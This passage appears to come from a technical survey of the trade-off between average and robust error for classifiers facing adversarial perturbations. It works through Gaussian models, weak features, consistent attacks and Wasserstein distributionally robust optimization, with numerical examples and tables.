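Setting ε = 0 gives the average error. The weights affect it only through c, and a larger c lowers both of its terms, so the best weights maximize c, whatever π and b are.

To find the best b, set the derivative to zero. This gives πe^(−(c+b)²/2) = (1 − π)e^(−(c−b)²/2), and taking logarithms leaves

b = ln(π/(1 − π)) / (2c).

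The solution requires c > 0. If the budget is so large that no weights give a positive c, no linear classifier has lower robust error than always predicting the more common class.

### Euclidean perturbations: balanced and unbalanced classes

Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm of w is ‖w‖₂ = 1, so c = w·μ − ε. The adversary subtracts ε whichever way w points, so the best direction is w = μ/‖μ‖₂ at every budget, which gives c = ‖μ‖₂ − ε.

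If the classes are equally common, the best b is zero at every budget too, so the same classifier minimizes both errors. For ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the lowest possible average error is 2.3%, and the lowest possible robust error at a budget of 0.5 is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%.

When one class is more common than the other, the best direction stays the same, but the best offset moves from ln(π/(1 − π))/(2‖μ‖₂) to ln(π/(1 − π))/(2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)). The adversary brings the two classes closer together, so the inputs are less informative, the class proportions matter more, and the boundary moves farther toward the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and label +1 on 20% of the inputs, for which the formulas give the following errors.

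| Classifier | b | Average error | Robust error | Errors on the rare class, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | −0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Lowest robust error | −1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always predicts −1 | – | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Under attack, the classifier with the lowest average error does slightly worse than one that ignores the input. The classifier with the lowest robust error does better, but it misclassifies most of the rare class. These mistakes add little to its average error because the class is rare.

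When the perturbation budget ε is small, minimizing robust error raises average error only slightly. The offset shifts in proportion to ε, and average error is flat near its minimum, so the increase in average error grows only like ε².

### Why other classifiers do not escape

In this Gaussian model, a neural network can't avoid the trade-off by using a curved boundary. Suppose the adversary moves every point by ε toward the mean of the other class, whatever the classifier. The moved data again form two Gaussian classes, now with means ±(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ. Any classifier's robust error is at least its average error on the moved data, which is at least the lowest average error any classifier can achieve on them. The linear classifier above has a robust error equal to this lower bound. Dobriban and colleagues use this argument for a problem with three classes and credit the two-class version to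 earlier work.

Their own theorem for two classes shows that, for any classifier, some linear classifier with weights μ has an average error and a robust error that are both at least as low. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality: among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. Varying b alone therefore gives all the best tradeoffs between the two errors. They also show that, for one-dimensional data, if a classifier made up of sufficiently wide intervals has a robust error close to the lowest average error, it must nearly coincide with a single threshold.

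Adding a third class can produce a conflict even in a symmetric problem. Suppose three classes with variance 1 are centered at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The classifier with the lowest average error assigns inputs between −0.35 and 0.35 to the middle class. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can move any point out of this interval unless it lies within 0.05 of zero, so almost no points of the middle class are classified correctly under attack, while the interval still causes errors on the outer classes. Among classifiers with two thresholds, the one with the lowest robust error never predicts the middle class. This raises the average error from 39.8% to 41.1% and lowers the robust error from 54.2% to 46.9%. The best thresholds for robust error are either equal or more than 2ε apart, so a small change in the class proportions can make the middle class's interval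 suddenly disappear.

Sometimes several classifiers tie for the lowest robust error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the tied classifiers have different average errors, and suggests that choosing carefully among them could reduce the conflict. An extreme case occurs in the formula above when the classes are balanced and ε = ‖μ‖₂. Then c is zero, and every offset b gives a robust error of exactly 50%. For ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the average errors of these classifiers range from 2.3% at b = 0 to 50%, so choosing b = 0 minimizes average error without raising robust error.

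Outside the Gaussian model, the best classifier may not be linear. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that when the decision boundary can take any shape, minimizing robust error moves it a distance of at most order √ε from the boundary with the lowest average error, or order ε if that original boundary is regular enough. A class as restricted as the linear classifiers has no such general guarantee.

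### Many weak features

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the direction of w matters as well. The dual norm is now the sum of the absolute weights, so

c = Σⱼ (wⱼμⱼ − ε|wⱼ|).

If the weight wⱼ has the same sign as μⱼ, feature j contributes |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). This is negative when |μⱼ| < ε, so the best weight on such a feature is zero. On the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are proportional to what is left of the means. The best w therefore points along the soft-thresholded mean η, whose entries are

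ηⱼ = sign(μⱼ) max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0),

and the corresponding c is ‖η‖₂. Dobriban and colleagues prove that this classifier, with b = ln(π/(1 − π))/(2‖η‖₂) when w has length 1, has the lowest robust error of any linear classifier. The argument with a fixed plan extends the result to all classifiers, because an adversary with budget ε can move the class means from ±μ to ±η.

In an example with balanced classes and ε = 0.2, the mean μ has one coordinate of 2 and ninety-nine of 0.1. The classifier with the lowest average error has weights proportional to μ. Since ‖μ‖₂² = 4 + 0.99 = 4.99, its average error is Φ(−2.234) = 1.3%. The absolute entries of μ sum to 11.9, and 2.234 − 0.2·11.9/2.234 = 1.168, so its robust error is Φ(−1.168) = 12.1%. Soft-thresholding μ leaves only the first coordinate. The classifier that uses only this coordinate has an average error of Φ(−2) = 2.3% and a robust error of Φ(−1.8)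 = 3.6%.

The difference comes from the weak features. Together they add 0.44 to the first classifier's mean margin, but the adversary can subtract 0.89 through them, which leaves a net contribution of −0.44. The strong feature contributes 1.79 and loses only 0.18. The table shows how the conflict grows with the budget. The average error of the classifier with weights μ is 1.3% at every budget.

| ε | Weights μ: robust error | Weights η: average error | Weights η: robust error |
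|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 12.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.4 | 45.9% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Once ε reaches 0.1, the weights η stop changing, so making the classifier robust to a larger ε does not increase its average error any further. But the robust error of the classifier with weights μ keeps rising toward 50% as ε grows.

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) had earlier used a similar model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to argue that the conflict can be unavoidable. Their strong feature equals the label y with probability q and −y otherwise. The other p features, which are weak, are independent and normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is now a small number. With q = 0.95, p = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has an average error of 5%, while one that averages the weak features has an average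 error of Φ(−η√p) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.13%.

An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The averaging classifier then misclassifies 99.87% of the points. The adversary can't reverse the strong feature's sign, because that takes a change of at least 1.

No classifier of any kind can combine the advantages of both. Consider a point with label +1 and a strong feature of +1. After the attack, it has the same distribution as an unaltered point with label −1 whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that labels the unaltered point correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one. Points with a correct strong feature are q/(1 − q) = 19 times as common as points with a misleading one, which leads to the bound

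robust accuracy ≤ q/(1 − q) × average error.

A classifier with 1% average error can thus have at most 19% robust accuracy. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the bound, since 19 × 5% = 95%.

### Class means that lie close together

The balanced Gaussian model has no conflict under Euclidean perturbations, but this depends on every direction having the same variance. Suppose one feature has class means ±2 and standard deviation 1, while a second has class means ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Each feature separates the classes equally well on unaltered data. The classifier with the lowest average error, 0.2%, puts ten times as much weight on the second feature as on the first. However, an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can shift the second feature from its class mean to the midpoint between the classes, and this classifier's robust error is 8.0%. The classifier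 with the lowest robust error has weights proportional to (1.89, 3.03), an average error of 1.1% and a robust error of 2.8%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss of accuracy for linear transformers, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. Except in a special case, adversarial training leaves their average error a fixed amount above the lowest possible value, even with unlimited data.

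With equally common classes, the average distance of the data from the boundary of an error-free linear classifier is at most half the distance between the class means, as in the images of lines above. Fawzi and colleagues extended this bound to classifiers that make errors. Let b = 0 and let every input have length at most M. For a misclassified point, y w·x/‖w‖₂ is negative, and the true distance exceeds it by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is at most 2M. Averaging over the data gives

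average distance from the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2M × average error,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. If the means are close together, every linear classifier with a low average error has a boundary close to the data, even if the classes are perfectly separable. The second feature in the example above is useful and fragile for this reason: its class means are only 0.4 apart, but its variance is so small that the classes hardly overlap. The bound does not show that two minimizers differ, since it only limits how robust an accurate classifier can be.

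The bound can also be loose. In the paper's experiment with handwritten 4s and 5s, where M = 1, the linear support vector machine had a training error of 4.8%, so the average-error term alone was about 0.1, more than the measured average distance of 0.08. For comparison, the nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. The narrow Gaussian kernel, which gave the greatest distance, also gave the lowest test error, 0.5% against 7.0% for the linear machine. A conflict among linear classifiers may therefore disappear when more flexible classifiers are available.

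### Whether the true label survives the perturbation

Robust error is defined on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget never changes the correct label, which is false in the Gaussian model. With balanced classes and ‖μ‖₂ = 2, an input 0.1 from the best boundary on the positive side has label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 60%. A step of 0.2 across the boundary reduces this to 40%. A classifier that changes its prediction after that step has chosen the more likely label for the new input, but the change counts as a robust error.

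Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that this flaw causes the reported conflict. They judge perturbations by a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference classifier gives x and x + δ the same label, and the classifier under study agrees with it at x but not at x + δ. They then use the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input its more probable label, as the reference. Any classifier that minimizes average error plus a nonnegative multiple of the new adversarial error, over all possible classifiers, is then itself a Bayes classifier.

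For the zero-one loss, the Bayes classifier has the lowest average error by definition. Its adversarial error is zero because the new definition measures that error as disagreement with the Bayes classifier. The classifier therefore minimizes both errors, so the increase from 2.3% to 6.7% in the balanced example comes entirely from perturbations that the new definition excludes.

Robust training can still be useful despite this result. If several Bayes classifiers exist, which can happen when the data leave part of the input space empty, minimizing average error alone does not determine which one the learner finds, and some may be much more fragile than others. Without the exclusion, Suggala and colleagues also require that almost no data lie within ε of a point where the more probable label changes. Overlapping Gaussian classes never satisfy this condition. The conflict also returns if the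 reference classifier is not a Bayes classifier, because the two terms then favor different labels.

### Consistent attacks

A classifier whose weights differ from the true ones remains vulnerable even when perturbations that change the label are excluded. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculated how much vulnerability remains. They assume that the probability of label +1 depends on x only through a true score w⋆·x. A consistent attack on a classifier with weights w is a perturbation δ within the budget that changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged, so δ must be perpendicular to w⋆ (w⋆·δ = 0). This condition is stricter than preserving the more probable label, so the resulting errors are lower bounds on the errors that all label-preserving attacks can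 cause.

For such a δ, adding any multiple of w⋆ to w leaves w·δ unchanged. The adversary can therefore change the score by at most ε‖w − νw⋆‖_* for every number ν, and the smallest of these bounds is attainable. With b = 0, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε D ≥ |w·x|, where D = min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖_*.

An unrestricted attack needs only ε‖w‖_* ≥ |w·x|. Under an ℓ2 budget, D is the length of the component of w perpendicular to w⋆, which is ‖w‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and w⋆.

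If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score w·x is normal with variance wᵀΣw. The probability that a consistent attack exists is then

2Φ(εD/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

When Σ = I/d, where I is the identity matrix, typical inputs have length about 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the argument of Φ then simplifies to ε√d sin θ. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and sin θ = 0.5, the adversary can change the classifier's predictions on 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 38% of points with consistent attacks and on 2Φ(1) − 1 = 68% with unrestricted attacks.

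These percentages include points that the classifier already gets wrong. We can compute errors instead if we assume that the label is always the sign of the true score. The angle between w and w⋆ is 30 degrees, so the classifier disagrees with the true rule on 30/180 = 16.7% of the inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues show that the robust error under consistent attacks with budget ε equals the ordinary robust error with budget εD/‖w‖_*, which is 0.05 here. Numerical integration gives a robust error of 41.9% under consistent attacks and 68.6% under unrestricted ones. Consistent attacks account for about half of the gap between average and robust error in this example, but would account for none of it if w pointed along w⋆.

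For a fixed budget and a fixed angle, the argument ε√d sin θ grows with the dimension. At d = 10,000, consistent attacks exist for practically every point in the example. Weights learned from a finite sample usually lie at some angle to the true weights, so this vulnerability is common in practice. It also depends on the data's covariance. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers with the same correlation with w⋆ but different leftover weights. Those with leftover weight in directions where the data hardly vary were more vulnerable, because such weight increases D but adds little to the typical size of the score.

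They also studied overparameterization, the use of more features than the problem needs. In their model, the label depends on d hidden variables, while the learner sees p noisy features derived from them and the adversary perturbs the hidden variables. They tuned robust training separately for each p. Over a moderate range of p, adding features lowered the error under consistent attacks but slightly raised the share of points that the classifier got right before a consistent attack and wrong after it. The error under consistent attacks is the sum of this share and the average error, so it fell because the average error dropped by more than the share rose. A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data behaved similarly. On two sets of real images, the share also rose with p, but the error under consistent attacks rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

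Vilucchio and colleagues prove that, for the logistic loss and ℓ2 attacks, both trends reverse in the limit of extremely many features. The classifier's correlation with the true weights shrinks toward zero, so its average error approaches 50%. The share of predictions that an attack newly makes wrong falls because fewer were correct before the attack, not because the classifier improved.

### How much of the conflict remains

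Requiring attacks to be consistent removes the conflict in the example with one strong and ninety-nine weak features. In that model the log-odds of label +1 are 2μ·x, so the true weights are μ. The classifier with weights μ is immune to consistent attacks, so its error under them equals its average error of 1.3%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature still has an error of 3.6% under consistent attacks, because an adversary can lower the strong feature by 0.2 and raise each weak feature by about 0.04, which leaves μ·x unchanged. This classifier has the lowest unrestricted robust error, but it is worse than the classifier with weights μ on both average error and error under consistent attacks.

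The same holds whenever the true score is linear and the learner can use its exact weights. Consistent attacks then do not increase the error of the classifier with the lowest average error, and no other classifier can have a lower error under these attacks.

People may not judge by the true score, though. Suppose they look only at the strong feature, much as a person reading a digit ignores faint changes in many pixels. They would then assign the same label after any attack that leaves the strong feature alone, even though the attack changes how probable each label is under the data distribution. Such an attack can still subtract 0.2·9.9/2.234 = 0.89 from the margin of the classifier with weights μ, which raises its error to Φ(−1.35) = 8.9%.

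| Perturbations allowed (ε = 0.2) | Weights μ | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Any within the budget | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| Those that keep μ·x fixed | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Those that keep the strong feature fixed | 8.9% | 2.3% |

By this human standard, about 70% of the damage to the classifier with weights μ remains, and minimizing average error still conflicts with minimizing robust error. The data distribution does not determine which standard is right, because that depends on whether the weak features are legitimate evidence about the label or just happen to correlate with it.

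## Worst-case error over nearby distributions

So far the adversary has had the same budget at every input, but real changes in data are often less even. A spammer, for example, may leave most messages alone and rewrite only the few that a filter just barely catches. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) allows for such changes by choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a given set of distributions. Ho-Nguyen and Wright analyzed this problem for the zero-one loss when the set is a Wasserstein ball. They found that a classifier's worst-case error depends only on how far the data lie from misclassification.

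### The Wasserstein ball with labels held fixed

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture two distributions as piles of sand and a transport plan as instructions for turning one pile into the other. Each grain here is a bit of probability at a labeled point (x, y). To hold the labels fixed, we make it infinitely expensive to change one:

cost of moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

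With this cost, the Wasserstein distance from the first section has order 1, and we write it as W₁(P, Q). The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains every Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ε. Each such Q has the same class proportions as P.

For a finite order p, the distance W_p is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the cost, under the transport plan that minimizes this average. A higher order penalizes long moves more heavily. At order ∞, the distance depends only on the longest move, however little mass makes it.

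A ball of order ∞ therefore lets all the mass move by up to ε, the same budget as in the earlier sections. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the worst expected loss over this ball equals the average of the worst loss within ε of each point, if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. For the zero-one loss, this quantity is the robust error. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, also show that the lowest robust error of any classifier equals the lowest possible average error on some pair of class distributions inside balls of order ∞. The Gaussian classes with their means moved toward each other, used above to show that no curved boundary avoids the trade-off, are such a pair.

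### The adversary's knapsack problem

Under an average budget, the adversary has to decide where to spend it. Let training point i have probability pᵢ and distance to misclassification rᵢ. Moving mass from this point by less than rᵢ causes no error, and moving it farther wastes budget. The only choice left is how much mass vᵢ to move from each point to the boundary, so the worst-case error is the largest value of

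Σᵢ vᵢ subject to Σᵢ rᵢvᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ pᵢ.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright recognize this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. All mass is equally valuable to the adversary, so the best strategy is to start with the mass that uses the least budget. Misclassified points have rᵢ = 0 and use none. The adversary then moves the correctly classified points in order of distance, nearest first, until the budget runs out, usually when only part of the last point's mass has been moved.

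Suppose that a classifier has four equally weighted training points at distances 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the decision boundary, and that ε = 0.1. With a per-point budget, the adversary can't move any of them across the boundary, so the robust error is zero. With an average budget, moving the nearest point uses 0.25·0.2 = 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is enough to move 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of the total mass from the next point. The worst-case error is therefore 25% + 10% = 35%.

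For a second classifier, all four distances are 0.3. The adversary can move 0.1/0.3 = 33% of the mass, so the second classifier has the lower worst-case error, although its mean distance is 0.3, compared with 0.925 for the first.

The same calculation works for any finite order p if rᵢᵖ replaces rᵢ and εᵖ replaces ε. For the first classifier, it gives these errors at ε = 0.1.

| Order of the ball | 1 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
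|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 35% | 25% | 6.25% | 0% |

Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates* that W_p never decreases as p grows. A ball of higher order and the same radius therefore contains fewer distributions, so the worst-case error over it is lower. The worst-case error at order 1 is thus an upper bound on the robust error with the same ε, and often a very loose one.

The worst-case error also depends on the adversary's freedom to split a training point's mass. If each point had to move as a whole, the first classifier's worst-case error would be 25%, and half of the budget would go unused. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks on neural networks are weaker because they move all of a data point's mass to a single place. Their attack searches for misclassified inputs near each data point and then divides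 the mass among them optimally. With a ball of order 2, it produced the lowest accuracy on every model they tested from three image collections. For neural networks, such an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because the search may miss the nearest misclassified input. For linear classifiers, the distances to misclassified inputs are known exactly, so the knapsack solution gives the exact worst-case error.

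### The dual formula

The worst-case error also has a formula that doesn't mention the adversary's plan:

worst-case error = min over t > 0 of { εt + E[max(0, 1 − t·r)] },

where r is the distance to misclassification of a random point from P. Ho-Nguyen and Wright take it from a general duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy, but one direction needs only a few lines. Suppose that some mass starts at distance r, moves by s and ends up misclassified. Then s ≥ r, so 1 ≤ (1 − t·r) + t·s ≤ max(0, 1 − t·r) + t·s. If the mass does not end up misclassified, the right-hand side is still at least zero. Averaging over all the mass, and using the fact that the average of s is at most ε, shows that no plan within the budget can cause more error than the expression in braces, whatever t is.

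The greedy plan attains this bound when 1/t is the distance of the last point it moves. In the four-point example that distance is 0.5, so t = 2, and the formula gives 0.1·2 + ¼(1 − 2·0.2) = 0.2 + 0.15 = 35%. Other values of t give larger bounds, such as 42.5% at t = 1 and 50% at t = 5.

We can think of a = 1/t as the adversary's reach. A point on the boundary contributes 1 to the expectation, and the contribution falls linearly to 0 at distance a and stays 0 beyond it. For a linear classifier, the objective becomes the ramp loss plus a penalty ε‖w‖_*, which is suitable for numerical optimization.

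If the distances have a continuous distribution apart from the errors at zero, the adversary moves exactly the points within some distance a of being misclassified. The worst-case error then equals the robust error when each point can move by up to a, where a is set so that the average distance moved is ε. One example is the balanced Gaussian classes from above, with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, an average error of 2.3% and Euclidean distances.

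| ε | Error with per-point budget ε | Reach a with average budget ε | Error with average budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.3% | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.46 | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.06 | 17.4% |

An average budget of 0.1 increases the error here as much as a per-point budget of 1.06. The contrast is greatest for small ε. Let g be the density of the distances just on the correct side of the boundary. A per-point budget of ε adds about gε to the error. With an average budget, moving every correctly classified point within a small distance a across the boundary uses about ga²/2 of the budget and adds ga to the error, so a budget of ε adds about √(2gε). This increase is larger because moving points very close to the boundary uses very little of the average budget.

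### Small radii and the maximum-margin classifier

Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that for small enough radii, minimizing the worst-case error gives the maximum-margin classifier, even on data that no classifier separates. Suppose there are n equally weighted training points. Let ρ* be the lowest training error that any available classifier attains. Among the classifiers with that training error, let γ* be the greatest achievable distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. If 0 < ε < γ*/n, then

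lowest worst-case error = ρ* + ε/γ*,

and any classifier that attains both ρ* and γ* is optimal. When these values are attainable, no other classifier is optimal. On separable data ρ* = 0, and with a Euclidean budget this is the classifier of Cortes and Vapnik.

The threshold follows from the knapsack problem. Moving all of the nearest correctly classified point, at distance γ*, uses γ*/n of the budget. If the budget ε is smaller than that, the adversary moves only part of this point, and the worst-case error is ρ* + ε/γ*, whatever the other distances are. A classifier with the same training error but a shorter nearest distance has a larger worst-case error because the same budget moves more mass. A classifier that misclassifies one more training point has an error of at least ρ* + 1/n, which is also larger. With unequal weights, the gap between ρ* and the next larger total weight of any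 set of training points replaces 1/n.

In a non-separable example, points on a line have label −1 at 0, 1 and 10 and label +1 at 3 and 4. The best classifiers misclassify only the point at 10, so ρ* = 20%. Among these classifiers, the one with its boundary at 2 is farthest from the points on either side, with γ* = 1. It is the best choice for every ε below 0.2, with a worst-case error of 20% + ε. Moving the misclassified point from 10 to 1,000 would not change these results, since its distance to misclassification is already zero.

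The threshold γ*/n is very small for ordinary sample sizes. With γ* = 0.1 and 10,000 training points, it is 0.00001. At half that radius, the maximum-margin classifier's worst-case error is 0.005 percentage points lower than that of a classifier with half the margin. A numerical method must resolve differences this small to benefit from the theorem.

### Larger radii and the conditional value-at-risk

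Above the threshold, the adversary can move more than one point, and the optimum depends on more of the distances. The relevant summary is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that is common in finance. For a fraction ρ, the CVaR of the distance is the average over the smallest fraction ρ of the distances:

CVaR_ρ(r) = max over t of { t + E[min(0, r − t)]/ρ }.

In the first four-point classifier, the smallest half of the distances consists of 0.2 and 0.5, so CVaR at ρ = ½ is 0.35. Multiplying the CVaR by ρ gives the cost of moving that fraction of the data to the boundary, here 0.175. The adversary can't push the error above ρ if doing so costs more than the budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright, generalizing a result by Xie, state this as an equivalence for 0 < ρ < 1:

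worst-case error ≤ ρ exactly when ρ·CVaR_ρ(r) ≥ ε.

Their second main theorem follows from it. For a fraction ρ between 0 and 1, let ε be ρ times the greatest CVaR that any classifier attains at that fraction. If ε is positive and finite, the lowest worst-case error at radius ε is ρ, and the classifiers that attain it are the ones with the greatest CVaR at ρ. The theorem doesn't require a finite sample.

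In practice the user chooses ε, and the solution then determines ρ. Suppose only the two classifiers with four points are available. At ε = 0.1 the lower worst-case error is 1/3, so the criterion is the average over the nearest third of the data. The second classifier is better, with an average of 0.3 compared with 0.275 for the first. At ε = 0.2 the lower worst-case error is 52.5%, and the first classifier is better, with a CVaR of 0.38 compared with 0.3. The preference changes at ε = 0.1125. The criterion includes only the nearest point when ε is very small, and more of the data as ε grows.

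### Comparison with other robustness criteria

The table compares the two classifiers by the mean distance, the robust error and the worst-case error over a ball of order 1.

| Criterion | Distances 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 | All distances 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.925 | 0.3 |
| Robust error, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Robust error, ε = 0.25 | 25% | 0% |
| Robust error, ε = 0.4 | 25% | 100% |
| Worst-case error, average budget 0.1 | 35% | 33% |
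| Worst-case error, average budget 0.2 | 52.5% | 67% |

CVaR approaches the mean distance as ρ approaches 1, but maximizing the mean is a poor criterion because points far from the boundary can make up for others that are close to it or misclassified. With a free offset b, the problem isn't well posed. Moving the boundary far away from all the data gives one class enormous distances and the other class distances of zero, so the mean grows without limit even though the classifier assigns every data point to the same class. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also cite a bound by Fawzi and colleagues that limits the mean distance more tightly when the average error is low.

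Robust error at a fixed budget ε only counts how many points lie within ε, so it cannot distinguish between classifiers whose distances all exceed ε. On separable data with ε < γ*, all of these classifiers have zero robust error on the sample, and the algorithm determines which one the learner returns. At any positive radius below γ*/n, the Wasserstein criterion selects the one with the largest minimum distance.

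The criteria agree when one classifier has the lowest robust error at every per-point budget. That classifier has the least data within any given distance of being misclassified, so it also has the greatest CVaR at every ρ. In the balanced Gaussian example with Euclidean perturbations, the classifier with w = μ and b = 0 has the lowest robust error for all budgets below 2. It therefore also minimizes the worst-case error over Wasserstein balls until that error reaches 50%, at a radius of about 0.61.

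Beyond this radius, always predicting the more common class is better. That classifier's worst-case error equals the share of the rarer class at every radius, because moving the inputs doesn't change its predictions. Minimizing worst-case error is therefore not useful when the radius is too large, and this happens at a much smaller radius with an average budget than with a per-point budget.

### Choosing the radius

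If the radius ε represents a known threat, such as the amount by which a new sensor may shift the readings, its value should be based on what is known about that threat. More often, ε has to account for the difference between the true distribution P and the training sample. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, interpret ε as the largest estimation error the user wants protection against.

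The most cautious rule makes the ball large enough to contain P with high probability. The worst-case error over the ball is then an upper bound on the true average error of every classifier. The drawback, as Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, is that the radius has to be of order n^(−1/max(2, d)) for data of dimension d. With 100 dimensions, a sample 100 times as large reduces the radius by only 4.5%. Choosing the n points more carefully does not avoid this slow rate in general.

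With labels held fixed, covering P is also impossible at any finite radius if the sample's class proportions differ from the population's. For example, if 48% of the sample and 50% of the population have label +1, the two distributions are infinitely far apart. One remedy is to treat the class proportions separately, since correcting them changes any classifier's error by at most the size of the discrepancy, which is two percentage points here.

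A ball can be useful without containing P. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) looks for the smallest ball that, with a chosen probability, contains some distribution for which the truly optimal parameters are optimal. For a fixed number of features, its radius typically corresponds to a distance of order 1/√n. In the paper's experiments on linear regression, choosing the radius this way performed about as well as cross-validation, which trains with many candidate values and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. Gao proved that, for finite samples and a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss bounds the true loss except for a remainder of order 1/n.

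These results don't directly cover the zero-one loss. Blanchet and colleagues use the derivative of the loss, and Gao assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate, whereas the zero-one loss jumps. For linear classifiers with b = 0 and Euclidean distances, the bound by Bandeira and colleagues in the first section fills the gap. Their average charge, written in terms of the distance, is the average of max(0, 1 − t·r) over the sample, with t = B/γ. Their first correction term is 2Rt/√n, where R is the greatest length of an input. The two together are the expression in the dual formula with

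ε = 2R/√n.

For any t fixed in advance, the dual expression at this radius bounds the average error, up to the small term that depends on the confidence level. Letting t depend on the data at most doubles the radius needed and slightly increases that term. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. For R = 1 and 10,000 training points, the radius is 0.02, which is 2,000 times the threshold for the maximum-margin theorem when γ* = 0.1. The CVaR theorem is therefore usually the relevant one at radii chosen for statistical reasons.

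The rate 1/√n also separates three kinds of large-sample behavior in sufficiently regular problems, according to results by Blanchet and Shapiro that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann report. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√n, its effect is negligible compared with the sampling noise, and the method behaves like ordinary training. If the radius shrinks at this rate, it acts as a regularizer whose effect is about as large as the noise. If it shrinks more slowly, its effect dominates the noise.

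According to Gao, users often select the radius by cross-validation. This is reasonable when the aim is low average error on data from P. However, cross-validation does not protect against a shift that is absent from the held-out data, and it may yield a radius near zero when robustness reduces accuracy.

More recent methods estimate the radius from data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) trains one model to predict the ball's center and another to predict its radius, then adjusts the radius on held-out data. In experiments on inventory and investment problems, this could make the guarantees more reliable, but it did not automatically produce smaller radii or better decisions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a reference value for the radius from conformal prediction,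 which uses held-out errors to set prediction ranges with guaranteed coverage. This value can be a starting point, but a ball of that radius need not contain P.

### Is the worst distribution plausible?

A common objection to Wasserstein balls is that the worst distribution may be unrealistic. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, the adversary takes all the probability mass on the correct side within 1.06 of the boundary and moves it onto the boundary. It is hard to think of a natural shift that would do this. The worst distribution also differs between classifiers, because each has its own boundary.

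Critics have found the same problem in other applications. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019), a paper on restricting the ball, points out that the worst distribution may put all its mass on one point, and that protecting against such cases can make decisions needlessly expensive. When the ball is centered on a sample, the worst distribution is always concentrated on a finite set of points, and *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) questions whether a method then guards against the right distributions. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the budget, which limits how far mass moves but not the relative change in an event's probability. Making a very rare event common can therefore use little of the budget.

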